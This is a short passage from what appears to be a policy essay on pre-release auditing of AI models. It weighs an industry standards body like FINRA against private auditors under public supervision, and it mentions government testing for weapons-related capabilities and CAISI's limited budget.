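A third option is an industry standards body that would test models before release. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in an essay, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Such a body could begin work quickly and would have the developers' expertise. Without a public supervisor, though, the companies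 it tested would control its rules and budget.

Private auditors under strong public supervision seem the better choice for routine audits, because governments would struggle to staff every audit and might face political interference. A public body should assign and pay these auditors. Government staff should repeat a sample of the auditors' work, test models for abilities related to weapons, and have the power to enter a company when an auditor reports a serious danger. The think tank interface recommends a similar mix for Europe, with grants to build up private assessors and more testing by governments. In the United States, CAISI could not take on this role with its current budget of $15 million.
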